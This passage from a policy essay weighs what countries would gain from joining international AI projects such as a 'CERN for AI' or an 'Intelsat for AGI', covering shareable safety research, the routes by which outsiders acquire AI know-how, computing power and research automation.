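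The ban would also make the necessity premise appear true. Countries outside the project would have to give up frontier training too, in return for cheap but restricted use of the models, a share of the profits and the right to trade in AI products. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. If this worked, the ban, rather than a lack of knowledge, would prevent any outsider from competing. The treaty would end no later than 2045 or five years after AGI arrives. If the members then stopped working together, the contractor would have the only experienced team, and its home country would start far ahead of its former partners.

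Under the two plans, taking part could mean any of the following:

| Role | Part in the work | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| Host of the CERN for AI | Secure teams on its territory | People who can train advanced models |
| Full member of the CERN for AI | Votes, and perhaps staff on the secure teams | Whatever its own staff bring home |
| Partial member of the CERN for AI | Less sensitive programmes | Basic research and use of some models |
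| Contractor to the Intelsat for AGI | Trains the models | Nearly all the know-how |
| Smaller founder of the Intelsat for AGI | Votes, money and some data centres | Access, profits and a way to stop the project |

A government deciding whether to join should therefore find out which of these roles it would play. Joining might still be worthwhile for a smaller founder of the Intelsat for AGI, especially one that could not afford to develop AGI alone. It would gain influence and a share of the benefits, but it should not expect to become a competitor.

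### Safety research that rivals can share

Both plans leave China outside the founding group. Rivals could still work together on AI safety, since an accident in one country might harm the others. But safety research can also make a model more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to say harmful things but also much more useful.

Bucknall and colleagues assessed four kinds of safety research by asking whether cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage:

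| Research | Example | Main risks for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may see sensitive equipment, and a partner may hide a flaw that lets it cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on how to report accidents | States may shape the rules to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre | A partner may use it to develop dangerous systems |
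| Evaluation | Testing what a model can do | Test methods may reveal how to get more out of a model |

They judged verification and protocols the most suitable for joint research. A way to prove how much computing power went into a model does little to improve anyone's models, and a common protocol consists mostly of what all sides already know. Evaluation is riskier because good testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. For instance, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many questions, and developers later built that instruction into their products.

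The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. AI may offer fewer safeguards that can be shared without revealing important information. Proving how a developer used its chips could require detailed knowledge of the chips, although some proposed methods would work without it.

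These ratings are careful judgements, not measurements, and they mostly concern information that one side might disclose. Collins's work on lasers and sapphire suggests that a joint team writing inspection software would probably also learn something about how the other side organises its research, even if the team never discussed a model. This could be seen as a risk or a benefit.

The research that rivals can most safely share does little to help anyone compete, so preparing for later competition is not a good reason for governments to take part in it. They can have other good reasons to do so.

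### Ways to learn without joining

As of late 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones, and their developers belong to no joint project. European companies were 6 to 12 months behind the leaders in December 2025, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025). No outsider came this close to the leaders in nuclear weapons, crewed spaceflight or EUV lithography, where gaps lasted for years. Joining a joint project is therefore not strictly required to compete in AI, and so far it has not been necessary in practice either.

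Publications once contained most of what a competitor needed. Welch and Schneider (2023), in *AI's Regulatory Future*, quote the argument that China would get the best American results even if collaboration stopped, because they "live on the internet for everyone in the world to access". Five days after the article appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, training data and computing power. Leading American companies now keep most such details secret and would probably not publish a paper like ResNet so quickly.

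Open-weight models have partly made up for this. Anyone with enough computing power can download one, run it and train it further for a new purpose. A country that starts from one avoids the most expensive stage of development, pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Users cannot tell from the weights how the developer chose the data or which experiments failed along the way, so they may not be able to make the next model from scratch. But researchers can examine and change the weights, which makes them far easier to learn from than the sealed parts of a fighter aircraft. Chinese companies now release the best open-weight models, so American secrecy affects other outsiders less than it would if American companies were their only source.

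Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. It works best if the leader sells access to its model, and leaders have reason to sell it because they need customers. An aircraft manufacturer can sell a fighter without teaching the buyer how to design one, but a competitor that collects enough of a model's good answers can use them to improve its own.

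Companies acquire knowledge that isn't written down by hiring each other's people. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's model team in the year to late 2026, and about 30 of them went to its Chinese competitor Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). One now runs Tencent's team for models that handle images and other media as well as text. The group that joined Tencent was larger than the British Mission at Los Alamos, and Tencent needed no agreement with ByteDance to hire them.

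Researchers also move between countries. Liu (2026) reports in *The returnees* that a growing number of AI researchers are going back to China. A few months earlier, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) presented new data in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* showing that American strength in AI endured and still rested on Chinese talent. Both can be true if some researchers leave while most stay. China gains experienced people when researchers return, but it has also lost many of the people its universities trained, including ResNet's lead author.

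Theft is another route. Lohn told a US congressional commission that many American AI companies are young and have little experience of sophisticated espionage (*Andrew Lohn Testimony*, 2026). Stolen model weights would be useful sooner than Klaus Fuchs's papers were, because a thief with enough computers could run the finished model without first building an industry. But the thief would need its own researchers to build a better model.

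### What computing power changes

These routes make knowledge easier to get, but they do not provide the chips needed to use it. Fewer and fewer Chinese companies still pre-train their own general models, and a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen can keep spending heavily on it. China has far more AI engineers than that dozen can employ, so a lack of money and chips must explain much of the decline. American export controls make the chip shortage worse, and China cannot buy the EUV machines it would need to make the best chips itself.

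Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Negele and colleagues. The proposed CERN for AI would increase that share, but by less than its cost suggests. Its €25 billion for data centres comes to about €8 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the $80 billion that Microsoft alone planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. The largest companies have increased their spending since. AI chips last only about four years, so a member that left the project with a share of its computers would soon have to replace them.

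Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the richest developer will not necessarily win. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that caught up with much better-funded competitors in early 2025, partly through new methods of training a model after the expensive first stage. DeepSeek is good evidence that a developer can compete without spending the most, but weaker evidence that a country can compete with hardly any chips, since the company had thousands of them.

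The strongest case for joint research in AI is the need for computing power. Training a model on tens of thousands of chips causes problems that never appear in small experiments. Chips fail in the middle of a run, or a model that was improving steadily suddenly gets worse. Engineers learn to handle these problems mostly by training large models, not by reading papers. Researchers in a country with no large computing centre cannot get that practice at home, but a joint project could give it to them.

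Such a country might in practice have to join before it could compete. If costs keep rising as Forethought expects, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and very few states could pay for one alone. But if a member later left, its engineers would know how to run a trillion-dollar project and its government would be unable to afford another. Britain had a milder version of this problem with plutonium after the war.

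### When AI does the research

The arguments so far depend on people holding the know-how. This is becoming less true, because AI systems now write most of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research. At the end of 2025, Negele and colleagues still found models consistently weak at work that needs tacit knowledge or long-term planning. Models have since become much better at long projects, and they can now supply some of the judgement that used to come from experienced engineers.

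AI systems could make joint research less important, just as machines for copying DNA made technicians with "golden hands" less important. If an AI system can design an experiment, notice what went wrong and fix it, a country without experienced researchers could rent the system or download an open-weight one, and it would not matter much that the country had sent no scientists to a joint laboratory twenty years earlier. A country with few experts would also have more absorptive capacity, because the system could explain a rival's paper and try out its method.

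AI could also concentrate know-how in fewer hands. The leading companies have more powerful models than the ones they sell, and they can use the stronger ones for their own research first, so outsiders would be relying on older models. A company with ten times as many chips can also run about ten times as many AI researchers.

A hypothetical example shows what this could do to the gap between competitors. Suppose a follower is nine months behind the leader and both work at the same speed. AI then triples the leader's speed for a year but does nothing for the follower. The leader does 36 months of work at the old pace while the follower does 12, so the gap grows from 9 months of work to 33. If the follower then obtains equally good AI, it can do those 33 months of work in 11. That puts it only two months further behind than at the start, but both now do three times as much work each month.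 Whether a state can still compete after a delay of a few months depends on what the leader can do in that time, and nobody yet knows how late a state can enter and still compete.

Automation would also change what members keep from a joint project. The British scientists who left Los Alamos could write a manual from memory. A researcher who has spent three years supervising AI systems will know how to set them tasks and check their answers, but perhaps not how the systems reached their best results. Much of the project's know-how would be in its models, which members could not take with them unless the agreement entitled them to a copy.

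ITER's members keep their licences if they withdraw, but neither AI plan guarantees similar rights to its most powerful models. Under the Forethought plan, a departing founder would have a fragment of the encrypted weights, and under the European one, the most dangerous models would never leave the institution's computers. There are good reasons for both rules, since anyone who steals or misuses such a model could do great harm. But a country that joined in order to compete later might lose access to a model that does research better than any of its scientists.
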